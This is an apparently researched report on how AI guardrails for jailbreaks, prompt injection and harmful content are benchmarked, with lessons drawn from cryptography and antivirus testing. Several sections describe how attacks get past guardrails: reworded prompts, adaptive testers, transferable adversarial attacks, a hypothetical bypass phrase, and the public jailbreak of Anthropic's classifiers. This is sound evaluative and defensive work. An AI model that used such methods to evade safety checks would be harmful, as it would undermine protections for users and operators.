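The 2025 claim that general models beat guardrails no longer holds for content moderation, mainly because the comparison now includes better guardrails. Qwen3Guard and its closest specialised rivals were not in the first BELLS test. Llama Guard 4 was in both tests and trailed the leading general models each time. The new leaders are also language models that their makers trained further to classify text, so they share much of the general ability that, according to the "bitter lesson", made general models better. Waibl and colleagues also ran each guardrail only on the job it was made for, so LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were not tested on the plain questions they had handled badly in 2025.

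For jailbreaks, the earlier result partly holds. General models still offer the best combination of high detection and tolerable false alarms, although Lakera Guard detects more. The first BELLS score missed some of the guardrails' false alarms because it counted only those on ordinary harmless requests. LLM Guard's false-positive rate was 0% on ordinary harmless requests in 2025 and about 50% on harmless requests in jailbreak form in 2026.

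However, more capable general models can miss more jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models, in which one model was newer or larger than the other. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five of the pairs, but in three of those five it also detected fewer jailbreaks. For example, GPT-5.4 detected 86.4% of jailbreaks, while GPT-5.2 detected 90.5%.

Results also go out of date. The researchers compared their moderation results with a run from about six months earlier, and roughly three quarters of the systems had stayed within two points. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, and its detection rate on answers rose by 7.8 points, most likely because the vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate on requests fell by 4.3 points even though its version name had not changed, and the researchers could not identify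 why. The testers' own software caused some of the larger changes, including a 9-point gain for one guardrail.

### Do high scores come from leaked test data?

When test cases leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without being good at the job. Such leaks are likely with public test collections, since anyone can train on them.

The most quoted evidence comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B, which later led BELLS-O, fell by 57.2 percentage points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The other published drops range from 6.5 to 45.6 points. People sometimes wrongly cite the Qwen3Guard result as a 57.2% drop that applies to guardrails in general.

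These accuracy figures depend on both how well each guardrail detects attacks and how many of the prompts are harmless. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through will therefore score lower on the new prompts even if it detects attacks equally badly in both sets. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its totals imply that its detection rate fell only from about 22% to 19%, assuming it did equally well on harmless prompts in both sets. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a fall from about 91% to 30%, so the mix of prompts does not explain its drop in accuracy.

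Young suspects that leaked data explains it but writes that the study cannot prove this. The new prompts are also much less explicit about their harmful purpose than the public ones, and their writers chose styles they expected to work. Some labels are debatable too. One published example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an honest customer could easily ask.

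BELLS-O offers a partial check, because it also contains both public and new prompts. Qwen3Guard detected 97.9% of the harmful requests from public collections and 91.0% of those that Waibl and colleagues wrote by hand. All 24 systems tested did at least slightly better on the public prompts, perhaps because many developers trained on them or because they are easier. But a model that had only memorised public tests would not detect 91% of new requests. The sharp drop that Young measured is probably due more to subtle wording than to leaked data, though both may contribute.

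The study also shows that choosing a guardrail by the size of its drop can be misleading. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts and 49.7% of the new ones.

Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail did so in 13.6% of its responses. Waibl and colleagues tested the same model, got a usable verdict on all 1,400 requests, and measured a detection rate of 87.6%, compared with Young's 44.8%. The two studies used different test prompts, but the instructions around those prompts may also have contributed to the gap. Waibl and colleagues used each guardrail's native format, while Young wrote instructions for each model. When Young tried seven formats on ShieldGemma 2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Before accepting a bad result, a vendor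 can fairly ask what instructions and format the outside tester used.

Young excluded commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Contracts therefore limit what outsiders measure as well as what customers may publish.

### Reworded attacks and new settings

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested whether defenses still work when attackers rephrase their prompts. A language model wrote 300 new versions of 60 attack prompts, changing the wording but keeping the purpose. One filter had stopped every jailbreak in the original test. On the reworded prompts, its block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. Limits on how much a client could use the service remained as effective as before, because they don't depend on wording.

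The filter was a list of eight text patterns that Maiorano built for the experiment. Maiorano describes it as in the style of Lakera Guard, but the result can't be applied to Lakera's product or any other commercial guardrail. Eight patterns were enough to get a perfect score on a fixed list of attacks, so such a score is weak evidence.

A detector can also fail when it is used in a different setting. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors and tested them on prompts from the same collections as the training data and on three new sets. They compared detection rates at fixed false-positive rates, so a detector could not score better just by flagging more prompts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, one detector caught about 96% of the attacks from the original collections and 59% of those in the first new set. A close variant caught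 31% of the attacks in a large set of injections.

The best detector changed from set to set. One set paired injections with harmless texts that contained suspicious words, such as "ignore". On that set, a simple method based on word frequencies scored best overall, ahead of far more sophisticated language models.

Akinrele and Gowda also ran LLM Guard on that set. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless texts, it caught 1 of 339 attacks, fewer than random guessing would have. Yet in BELLS-O, LLM Guard detected 85.4% of the injections in one public collection and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless texts. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second result, but a buyer whose customers write about computer security, and so often use the vocabulary of attacks, would get results closer to the first.

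Defences with near-zero failure rates on fixed tests have failed against adaptive testers, who change each attempt based on what the product blocked before. Akinrele and Gowda cite research that found many injection detectors ineffective against such testers.

### Comparisons run by vendors

Vendors also publish comparisons, and their own products tend to do well in them. In April 2026, staff at the Chinese company that makes DKnownAI Guard compared it with three rivals, using 1,018 entries from eight public collections of attacks and harmful prompts (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*).

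| Product | Harmful entries detected (of 852) | Harmless entries flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but it led Lakera by only 10 entries on detection and AWS by one entry on false positives. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 166 harmless entries, a 95% interval around DKnownAI Guard's false-positive rate runs from about 6% to 15%, which includes the rates of all three rivals. The interval around its detection rate includes Lakera's. The report is decent evidence that DKnownAI Guard and Lakera Guard detected more of these entries than the other two did, but it is no evidence that DKnownAI Guard is the best of the four.

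Several design choices could have helped the vendor's product, even if everyone acted in good faith:

- The vendor decided the right answers. The original collections labelled all 1,018 entries as malicious or harmful, and the vendor relabelled 166 of them as harmless. People who decide what their own product should block will probably label borderline cases the way it does. The report doesn't mention any outside labeller.
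- The vendor also decided what counted as a block. Azure's harmful-content filter returns a severity level, and any level above zero counted, which raises both its detection rate and its false alarms. For Lakera, only high-confidence results counted. Other cut-offs might be just as reasonable and could change the order.
- All the data were public, and the report doesn't say whether the vendor had kept these collections out of its product's training.
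- No entry came from ordinary traffic. Even the harmless ones came from collections of attacks, so a buyer can't use the false-positive rates to predict how many real customers a product would block.

To their credit, Li and colleagues published the raw counts and the rules for counting a block, so readers can find these problems. Many advertised detection rates come with less detail.

The AI Guardrails Index (2025), published by the vendor Guardrails AI, ranks 24 systems across six categories. Waibl and colleagues note that the vendor's own products lead most of them. The categories include jailbreaks and private data, but also keeping a chatbot on topic and stopping it from mentioning competitors. A vendor that picks the categories can include jobs its product was built for and rivals' products were not. The Index does report speed, which few earlier comparisons did. For accuracy it uses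 F1, a single number that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that were correct. Two products with the same F1 can make very different mistakes, and F1 also changes with the share of harmful cases in the test, which the vendor chooses.

Outside results deserve the same questions about data and settings. Lakera Guard is the commercial product with the most published measurements, and its rates vary widely even among testers who don't sell it:

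| Tester and type of case | Harmful cases detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mariaccia and colleagues, plain requests | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Waibl and colleagues, plain requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Waibl and colleagues, injections | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Li and colleagues, mixed attacks | 95.3% | 12.7% |

Every false-positive rate in the table is at least 100 times the roughly 0.1% in Lakera's own evaluation guide. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Lakera's is for a tuned installation on a customer's own traffic. None of these testers had such traffic, and Waibl and colleagues used the default policy, so buyers who want to know whether 0.1% is realistic have to measure the rate on their own traffic.

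## Should a buyer accept a safety claim whose basis is secret?

CrowdStrike doesn't publish the tests behind its 99% detection figure, and many vendors of commercial guardrails also keep secret how their products work. Their reason, that attackers can read documentation too, is plausible. Makers of ciphers long gave the same reason, with such poor results that most cryptographers now treat a secret design as a warning sign. But some differences between guardrails and ciphers support the vendors' case for secrecy.

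### How cryptographers came to distrust secret designs

A cipher makes a message unreadable to anyone who lacks the key, a string of digits that sender and receiver share. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because an army can change a stolen key within hours, while changing the cipher means new equipment and training for everyone who uses it.

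The principle tells designers to assume that the design will leak, though it doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A designer who has made that assumption loses little by publishing, and gains outsiders who look for mistakes.

Designers need those outsiders because they are poor judges of their own work. Schneier wrote in *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer* (1998) that anyone can create a cipher that they can't break themselves, which is now known as Schneier's law. The useful evidence is who else tried to break the cipher and how hard they tried. A guardrail needs the same outside testing if the people who built it also wrote the attacks in its benchmark.

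Cryptographers call worthless security products "snake oil". Matt Curtin's *Snake Oil FAQ* (1998) and a 1999 issue of Schneier's newsletter listed warning signs, including secret algorithms, claims of unbreakability, supposed mathematical breakthroughs and contests offered as proof of security. Curtin also warned against products that the US government had cleared for export, because export rules at the time mostly allowed only weak encryption. These signs only help a buyer decide which vendors to question first, since a sound product can have exaggerated marketing.

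### MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used to open office doors and pay bus fares. Philips's chip division, later NXP, launched it in the 1990s with a secret cipher called CRYPTO1. By 2008 about 200 million cards were in use. London's Oyster card used the chip, and so did a card that the Netherlands was introducing for all its public transport. The key had only 48 bits, few enough for specialised hardware to try all of the roughly 280 trillion combinations, and outsiders could not check the rest of the design.

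In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed much of the cipher from the chip itself. In March 2008 a group at Radboud University showed that it could clone access cards, and the Dutch government tightened security at its buildings. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the group from publishing its paper. The court refused in July, reasoning that any damage would come from the sale of a flawed chip, not from an article about the flaws.

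The paper, *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia and colleagues, 2008), appeared that October. Its attack recovered a key in less than a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. The attack exploited other weaknesses in the design, so it didn't need to try all 280 trillion keys. Public review would probably have found those weaknesses. Operators then faced the problem Kerckhoffs had described. Changing the keys didn't help, so they had to replace the cards.

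### The TETRA radio ciphers

TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s. Its users in many countries include police forces, armies, and operators of pipelines, railways and power grids. ETSI, the European standards body behind it, published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret. Approved manufacturers could see them under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first thorough outside analysis of TETRA, published after more than two decades of secrecy. The researchers recovered three of the four ciphers from an off-the-shelf Motorola radio and its software, and found five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. According to their website, TETRA:BURST, the research took more than two and a half years, including over a year and a half of confidential warnings to the affected parties.

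TEA1, the cipher for general commercial use, had the most embarrassing flaw. Its advertised key has 80 bits, but the cipher shrinks it to 32 before using it. That leaves about 4 billion possible keys instead of about 10²⁴, and the researchers could find the right one in under a minute on a laptop.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI group, why customers had not been told that TEA1's key was reduced to 32 bits. He said that the algorithms were private and that a full-strength cipher could not have been exported. He also supposed that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, the researchers later broke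 TEA1 on a laptop from 1998.

ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" for the weakness in its TETRA cipher because export rules had determined the cipher's strength, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that weakening a cipher under such rules is the definition of a backdoor. The choice of word matters little to a pipeline operator who paid for an 80-bit key and got the protection of a 32-bit one.

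Murgatroyd had a better argument about the other vulnerabilities, which were in the protocol, a part of the standard that anyone could read. Meijer and colleagues agree that outsiders could have found one of the most severe flaws without seeing the ciphers. They suspect that the secrecy discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. Even so, publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it.

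ETSI's agreement kept law-abiding researchers from seeing the specifications, which hostile governments probably had anyway. ETSI at first kept its replacement ciphers secret too because, Murgatroyd said, governments strongly recommended it. Zetter then reported in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* that ETSI was reconsidering. In November 2023, it decided to publish both the old and new ciphers.

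ETSI had recommended that TEA1 users add a second layer of encryption. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025) reports that in 2025 the same researchers found that one product providing this layer cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits. Customers who added that product to protect TEA1 therefore still had a secret weakness in their encryption.

### Open competitions

The US standards institute, NIST, chose its main cipher in public. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a design, on condition that the designers publish it in full and explain their choices. Fifteen designs qualified, and the rival teams tried to break one another's ciphers. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented its cipher, MAGENTA, at the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found a serious weakness the same day. NIST picked a Belgian design in 2000 and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard, or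 AES, in 2001.

According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), AES has withstood every significant attack since then, including non-public testing by the National Security Agency. Researchers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds, or repetitions of the basic scrambling step. Full AES has 10 rounds when used with its shortest key. In July 2026 an Anthropic model made the best attacks on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Even that attack would require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is far beyond anything practical.

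The competition gave capable people a motive to find and publish flaws in rival designs. People have much less motive to do this in the guardrail market, partly because some vendors' contracts forbid publishing test results.

### HAWK: what two years of open review missed

Open review can also miss things. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message), was a candidate in a later NIST competition, for signatures that would resist quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

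On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that roughly halves the effective key length of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the attack was published. Doubling the keys would have restored its strength but removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

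The process worked in the sense that nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. It also nearly worked without AI. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week.

Publishing HAWK also made it possible to refute a false claim about it. In June 2026 four researchers proposed a far more damaging attack, which depended on several untested assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes building most of the attack in two days with AI help and finding that one assumption failed. When Saarinen doubled the size of the scheme, a quantity that drives how much computation the attack needs grew about 360-fold, much faster than the proposal allowed. A vendor of a secret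 product can't refute an unfair claim this way, because outsiders can't check the vendor's reply.

A buyer should be wary of a claim like "independently reviewed for two years", because who did the review, what tools they used and how much effort they made matter more than how long it took. As AI makes expert scrutiny cheaper, an old review also becomes weaker evidence, because attackers can now search for flaws more thoroughly than the reviewers could.

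### Published designs with unexplained choices

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. Software uses such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict their output can read the encrypted traffic. The formula was public, but it used two constants whose origin the standard did not properly explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number relating them and used it to predict all later output from a small sample. Nobody could tell from the standard whether anyone had kept such a number.

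In 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it, but products containing it had already passed official certification. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the backdoor as established fact.

That episode cast suspicion on other numbers from the NSA. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of the web's security now relies on. The NSA had supplied the "seeds" for them without explanation. A designer makes a curve by running a seed through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking value, and deriving the curve from the result. Working backwards from a desired curve to a seed is impractical, but a designer who knew of a secret weakness could try seeds until one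 produced a weak curve. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee said to have made the seeds by hashing a phrase, had forgotten the phrase.

The explanation came in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summed it up as "It's just timestamps". The NSA had produced the seeds with an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on the computer's clock, rather than deriving them from a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with separate code that produced the same seeds.

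The result limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Valsorda allowed for any starting time in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each starting time, and got barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The one concrete technique that cryptographers had proposed for planting a weak curve relied on 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Oddly, the published curves use only about half of the valid seeds that the method produces, but Valsorda's allowance covers this.

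Few specialists had seriously worried about the curves, but the doubts lasted for years. A short note in 2000 could have prevented most of them.

Vendors have similar freedom when they put together a benchmark. A vendor that picks 8 test collections out of 20 has 125,970 possible selections and can report the most flattering one, even if every collection is public and every count is correct. The vendor therefore has to explain its selection as well as publish it, or better, commit to it before running any tests.

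### Does the lesson carry over to guardrails?

Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because the only part that must stay secret is a key, which users can replace. A guardrail has no such key, and its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If the vendor publishes the weights, attackers can run their own copy, try millions of messages without anyone noticing, and send the airline only the ones that passed. The vendor can train a new version, but this takes longer than changing a key, and some of the old attacks may still work. If the guardrail runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor can log each attempt and limit how many each customer makes.

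Secrecy provides less protection than this suggests, because attackers can practise on a similar product. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes attacks developed on open models and then tried on closed ones. They worked for roughly half of the harmful requests on GPT-4 but only about 2% on Claude 2. These were language models, not guardrails, and all are now old, but the difference in results shows that a buyer can't assume secrecy works or that it is useless.

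Guardrails also differ from ciphers in that secrecy hinders testers much less. The maker of a guardrail usually claims an error rate, which outsiders can measure without seeing the weights, as Waibl and colleagues did for Lakera Guard. Without the design, outsiders can hardly assess a cipher maker's claim that no practical attack exists.

The best argument for publishing weights is that a test that only counts errors can miss a rare failure. Suppose a guardrail lets through any message containing a particular phrase, by accident or by design. A test with 10,000 ordinary attacks would probably never include the phrase. Researchers with the weights could search for such exceptions systematically, though they might still miss a well-hidden one. Secrecy is also hard to maintain for software that customers install themselves. Meijer and colleagues argue that a secret built into millions of devices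 eventually gets out. Someone who steals a guardrail's weights is also unlikely to tell its users.

The best argument against publishing a guardrail's weights is that doing so could expose weaknesses nobody knows how to repair. Openness helped cryptography because attacks led to better designs. For example, other teams broke MAGENTA, and users got AES instead. But nobody has yet built a guardrail that reliably withstands adaptive attackers who hold its weights. Publishing them could therefore harm the public immediately, while the benefit would depend on future research.

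On balance, a vendor that hosts its guardrail can reasonably keep the weights secret, but it has no good reason to hide its error rates, how it measured them, or the limitations it knows about. With TEA1, ETSI made the mistake of hiding a known limitation. It could have disclosed that the key was effectively 32 bits long and kept the rest of the cipher private, a point Zetter put to Murgatroyd.

Buyers can apply Kerckhoffs's principle without asking for the weights, by asking what the detection rate would be if the attacker had a copy of them and whether anyone has measured it. For a guardrail that runs on customers' own machines, this is the more relevant rate, because a copy will probably leak. A vendor that has never measured this rate doesn't know how much its claim depends on secrecy.

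### Between full disclosure and none

A vendor can show the product's internals to selected testers under a confidentiality agreement. This can reveal flaws that outside testing would miss, without helping attackers. The results cover only what those testers found in the time they had, and their value depends heavily on who chose the testers and what the testers may publish.

This arrangement can fail. TETRA manufacturers saw the ciphers under such an agreement, but customers still didn't learn about the 32-bit key. When the researchers noticed an odd component in another of the ciphers, TEA3, Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who said it did not weaken the cipher. Zetter pointed out that a government might say that either way. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, then examined the component and called it very poorly done, but could not see a way to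 exploit it. The government's answer seems to have been right, but outsiders had little reason to believe it until someone independent could check. A buyer should therefore ask whether the testers could publish an unfavourable result without the vendor's consent. The same question applies when AI companies give outside evaluators access to their models.

A vendor that publishes its **methods and error rates** commits to a claim that others can contradict. It should also publish the raw counts and the rules for labelling the test cases, along with the details that any performance claim needs. The published figures may still be wrong, but an outsider can repeat the test on fresh cases, and a large discrepancy would need an explanation. The vendor or tester can publish the procedure and some sample cases while withholding the rest. This is the easiest kind of disclosure, and it gives attackers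 little they couldn't learn by using the product.

Some vendors offer **bounties**, which are rewards for anyone who defeats the product. Contests like these appear on the snake-oil lists because, although a successful claim proves a weakness, an unclaimed prize proves much less. Perhaps nobody capable tried, the rules excluded the likely attacks, or a working attack was worth more to criminals than the prize.

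In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for defeating a prototype guardrail around one of its models. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying, and that none found a single method that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised version, which it had tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Within about a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge. The earlier result was decent evidence about the prototype, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to the later version.

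Bounties work best when anyone can check a winning entry. HAWK's designers published a weakened version as a target, and Anthropic's code recovers that version's keys in a few hours. In 2023, Valsorda offered a bounty for the origin of the curve seeds, and he could confirm an answer by using it to generate the same numbers. For a guardrail, the vendor should agree with an outside judge beforehand on what counts as a harmful answer, since otherwise the vendor can reject an inconvenient winning entry.

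A **cryptographic hash** solves a narrower problem, showing which version was tested. The tester computes a hash of the weights, thresholds, instructions and other settings, and publishes it with the results. Changing a single digit in any of these produces a different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second version with the same hash. A customer who installs the product can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

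The hash shows that two copies are identical but doesn't measure their quality. It is less useful for a hosted service, because the vendor could send the right hash while running a different model. Hardware that reports which software it is running can help, but the customer then has to trust its maker. Testers can also hash their test cases. If they publish that hash before the test and the cases afterwards, anyone can check that nobody replaced the difficult ones. If the list is short or predictable, testers should add a long random number before hashing, so that the vendor can't guess the cases and check them against the hash.

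A **zero-knowledge proof** goes further. It is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A vendor could use one to prove how many test cases its guardrail judged correctly while keeping the weights secret:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the vendor from changing them unnoticed.
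2. The tester then releases labelled test cases that the vendor has not seen.
3. The vendor runs the model on them and publishes the number of correct verdicts, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. Anyone can verify the proof. In effect, it turns the whole calculation into equations and checks them at random points, so a false result would almost certainly fail.

In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Zhang, Fang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a decision tree without revealing the tree. A decision tree is a simple model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Proving its accuracy on 5,000 cases took about 250 seconds. Language models need far more calculation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes each, 1,000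 test cases would take more than ten days. Newer methods may be much faster, and many guardrails are smaller than that model.

Such a proof would stop a vendor from inventing a score or using a stronger model for the test. It would not show that the labels were right or that the cases resembled the airline's traffic. It also would not cover an attacker who adapts to the guardrail, because it concerns only the listed cases. The airline would also need evidence that the committed model is the one screening its messages, which could require another proof for each message. A buyer who trusts an independent laboratory can get nearly the same information at a much lower cost by having it send the cases to the live service and count the errors.

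## What has independent testing of security products shown to work and to fail?

For decades, independent labs have tested antivirus programs and firewalls, which filter a network's traffic. The labs have caught a vendor submitting a special version of its product and have pushed other vendors to fix serious flaws within weeks. They have also published wrong results, and many depend on money from the companies they test. Some of these labs now test guardrails too.

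### How a lab tests a product

An antivirus lab installs each product on identical computers, exposes them to malware and counts how often the product stops it. AV-Comparatives' press releases describe a three-part test series for business products. One part exposes the products to threats as a user would meet them on the web, another tests them against a collection of malicious files, and a third measures how much they slow a computer down.

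Test results depend heavily on the choice of samples. Every vendor's product detects old, common malware, so labs look for recent samples. They remove near-duplicates, because otherwise a product could lose points hundreds of times for missing a single family of malware. They also check that each sample is harmful, because a lab that mistakes a harmless file for malware will mark down the products that rightly left it alone.

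Labs also have to choose which settings to test. Home users rarely change the defaults, so it makes sense to test home products with them. Companies often adjust the settings, and a lab may let vendors do the same before a business test. Either choice is reasonable if the lab publishes the settings, since buyers can then check whether they would use the product that way.

A lab also needs harmless samples, such as ordinary programs and normal network traffic. Without them, the strictest product wins.

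After the test, vendors usually see which attacks their products missed and can dispute the results. Disputes correct real mistakes, but vendors have no reason to report mistakes in their own favour, so the corrections tend to raise scores. A lab can offset this by rechecking some of the passes as well as the disputed failures.

Readers often get the reports free, and vendors pay instead. Depending on the lab, vendors pay to take part, see detailed data, have a product tested privately or use the results in advertising. A vendor with a poor result won't buy advertising rights, so a lab can sell more of them when more products do well. That doesn't prove that any particular lab is lenient, but experiments with auditors suggest that it matters who pays.

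Awards are often less informative than the scores behind them. AV-Comparatives gave its approval seal to every product in a large business test it ran in 2025. They may all have deserved it, but the seal can't help a buyer choose among them. For two other 2025 tests, AV-Comparatives published the full method, the scoring and an analysis of each attack step, which are much more useful.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and labs, sets rules for testing security products. When AMTSO (2025) confirmed that an antivirus test complied with its standard, the criteria it listed included notifying the vendors, sending them the test plan on time and publishing the plan. These rules make a test fairer to vendors and easier for outsiders to examine. But a lab could follow all of them and still use a poor collection of attacks, so AMTSO compliance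 doesn't guarantee that the results are accurate.

Under the standard, a vendor can become a "participant", which gives it certain rights in return for formal promises. Labs can also test other vendors' products, and AMTSO calls those vendors "included". Few vendors become participants. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two participants and six included vendors.

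### Qihoo 360's special test version

The Chinese company Qihoo 360 offered an antivirus program with several detection engines, including its own and one licensed from Bitdefender. In April 2015, the testing labs AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly announced that Qihoo had been sending them a different configuration from the one most of its customers used. The test version had Bitdefender's engine on and Qihoo's own off by default, while the version for Qihoo's main market had the reverse. The labs concluded that customers were getting considerably less protection and probably more false alarms than the test results implied. They withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year.

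Qihoo acknowledged adjusting some settings for the tests. Customers could switch on the Bitdefender engine themselves, and a vendor may have good reasons to vary the defaults by market, since a second engine can slow down an old computer. But Qihoo could have told the labs about the difference, and customers who saw the award would naturally have assumed it applied to the program they had installed.

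The labs had correctly measured the product they were given, but customers were using a different one. Vendors of hosted guardrails could make the same switch more easily, by applying stricter settings or a better model to any account they recognise as a lab's. Labs can guard against this by also opening an ordinary customer account under another name and sending some of the same cases through both accounts.

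### NSS Labs against CrowdStrike and AMTSO

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, compared products that protect office computers and planned to publish the results at a security conference in February 2017. CrowdStrike asked a federal court to block publication of the results for its product, Falcon. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the comparison, giving Falcon its lowest rating, "Caution".

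CrowdStrike had earlier paid NSS Labs for private tests and found them badly flawed. It said it then declined to take part in the public test, and that NSS Labs obtained Falcon through another company, in breach of the licence. It also objected that the test was incomplete. NSS Labs replied that buyers need results that vendors can't veto. If a lab needs permission, vendors who expect to do badly will refuse.

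CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in 2019, and NSS Labs retracted its result for Falcon. It conceded that the published figures were inaccurate because it had not finished testing Falcon and had not properly switched on the product's prevention features. CrowdStrike was right about the result, but NSS Labs may still have been right that a lab doesn't need a vendor's permission to test a product. A lab can let the vendor check the settings first without asking for its consent to the test. Such a check could have prevented the wrong rating, which buyers had two years to act on.

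NSS Labs had meanwhile opened a second dispute by suing AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under US competition law in September 2018. It accused them of conspiring to use AMTSO's standard to shut out labs that didn't follow it, and challenged the licence clauses that forbid testing. AMTSO denied the accusations and defended the standard as a voluntary way to make tests open and fair.

NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019, so no trial settled whether there had been a conspiracy. Its worry was reasonable, since vendors benefit from rules that make critical tests harder. But the Falcon result shows why vendors also have a legitimate interest in seeing the test plan and disputing mistakes. AMTSO's current rules seem a fair compromise, because they require the lab to notify vendors but allow it to test products whose makers don't sign up.

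NSS Labs closed in 2020, a year after a private equity firm took it over, and some of its former staff relaunched it in 2025.

### Why large vendors left MITRE's 2025 evaluation

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tests security products by imitating the known methods of a real hacking group, step by step, and recording what each product detects. It publishes the detailed results without an overall score or ranking. Vendors then publish their own interpretations, and in 2024 Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne all advertised 100% detection.

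None of the three took part in 2025, and the number of vendors fell from 19 to 11. AMTSO (2025) listed the results among its recent releases that December.

The vendors said they wanted their engineers to work on products and customers' needs instead. This is plausible, because preparing for the evaluation takes a lot of work, and a test in which several rivals all claim 100% does little to distinguish them. MITRE said it keeps making the evaluation harder, for example by adding attacks on cloud systems in 2025, and never meant it to be a contest. It also acknowledged that it should consult vendors more.

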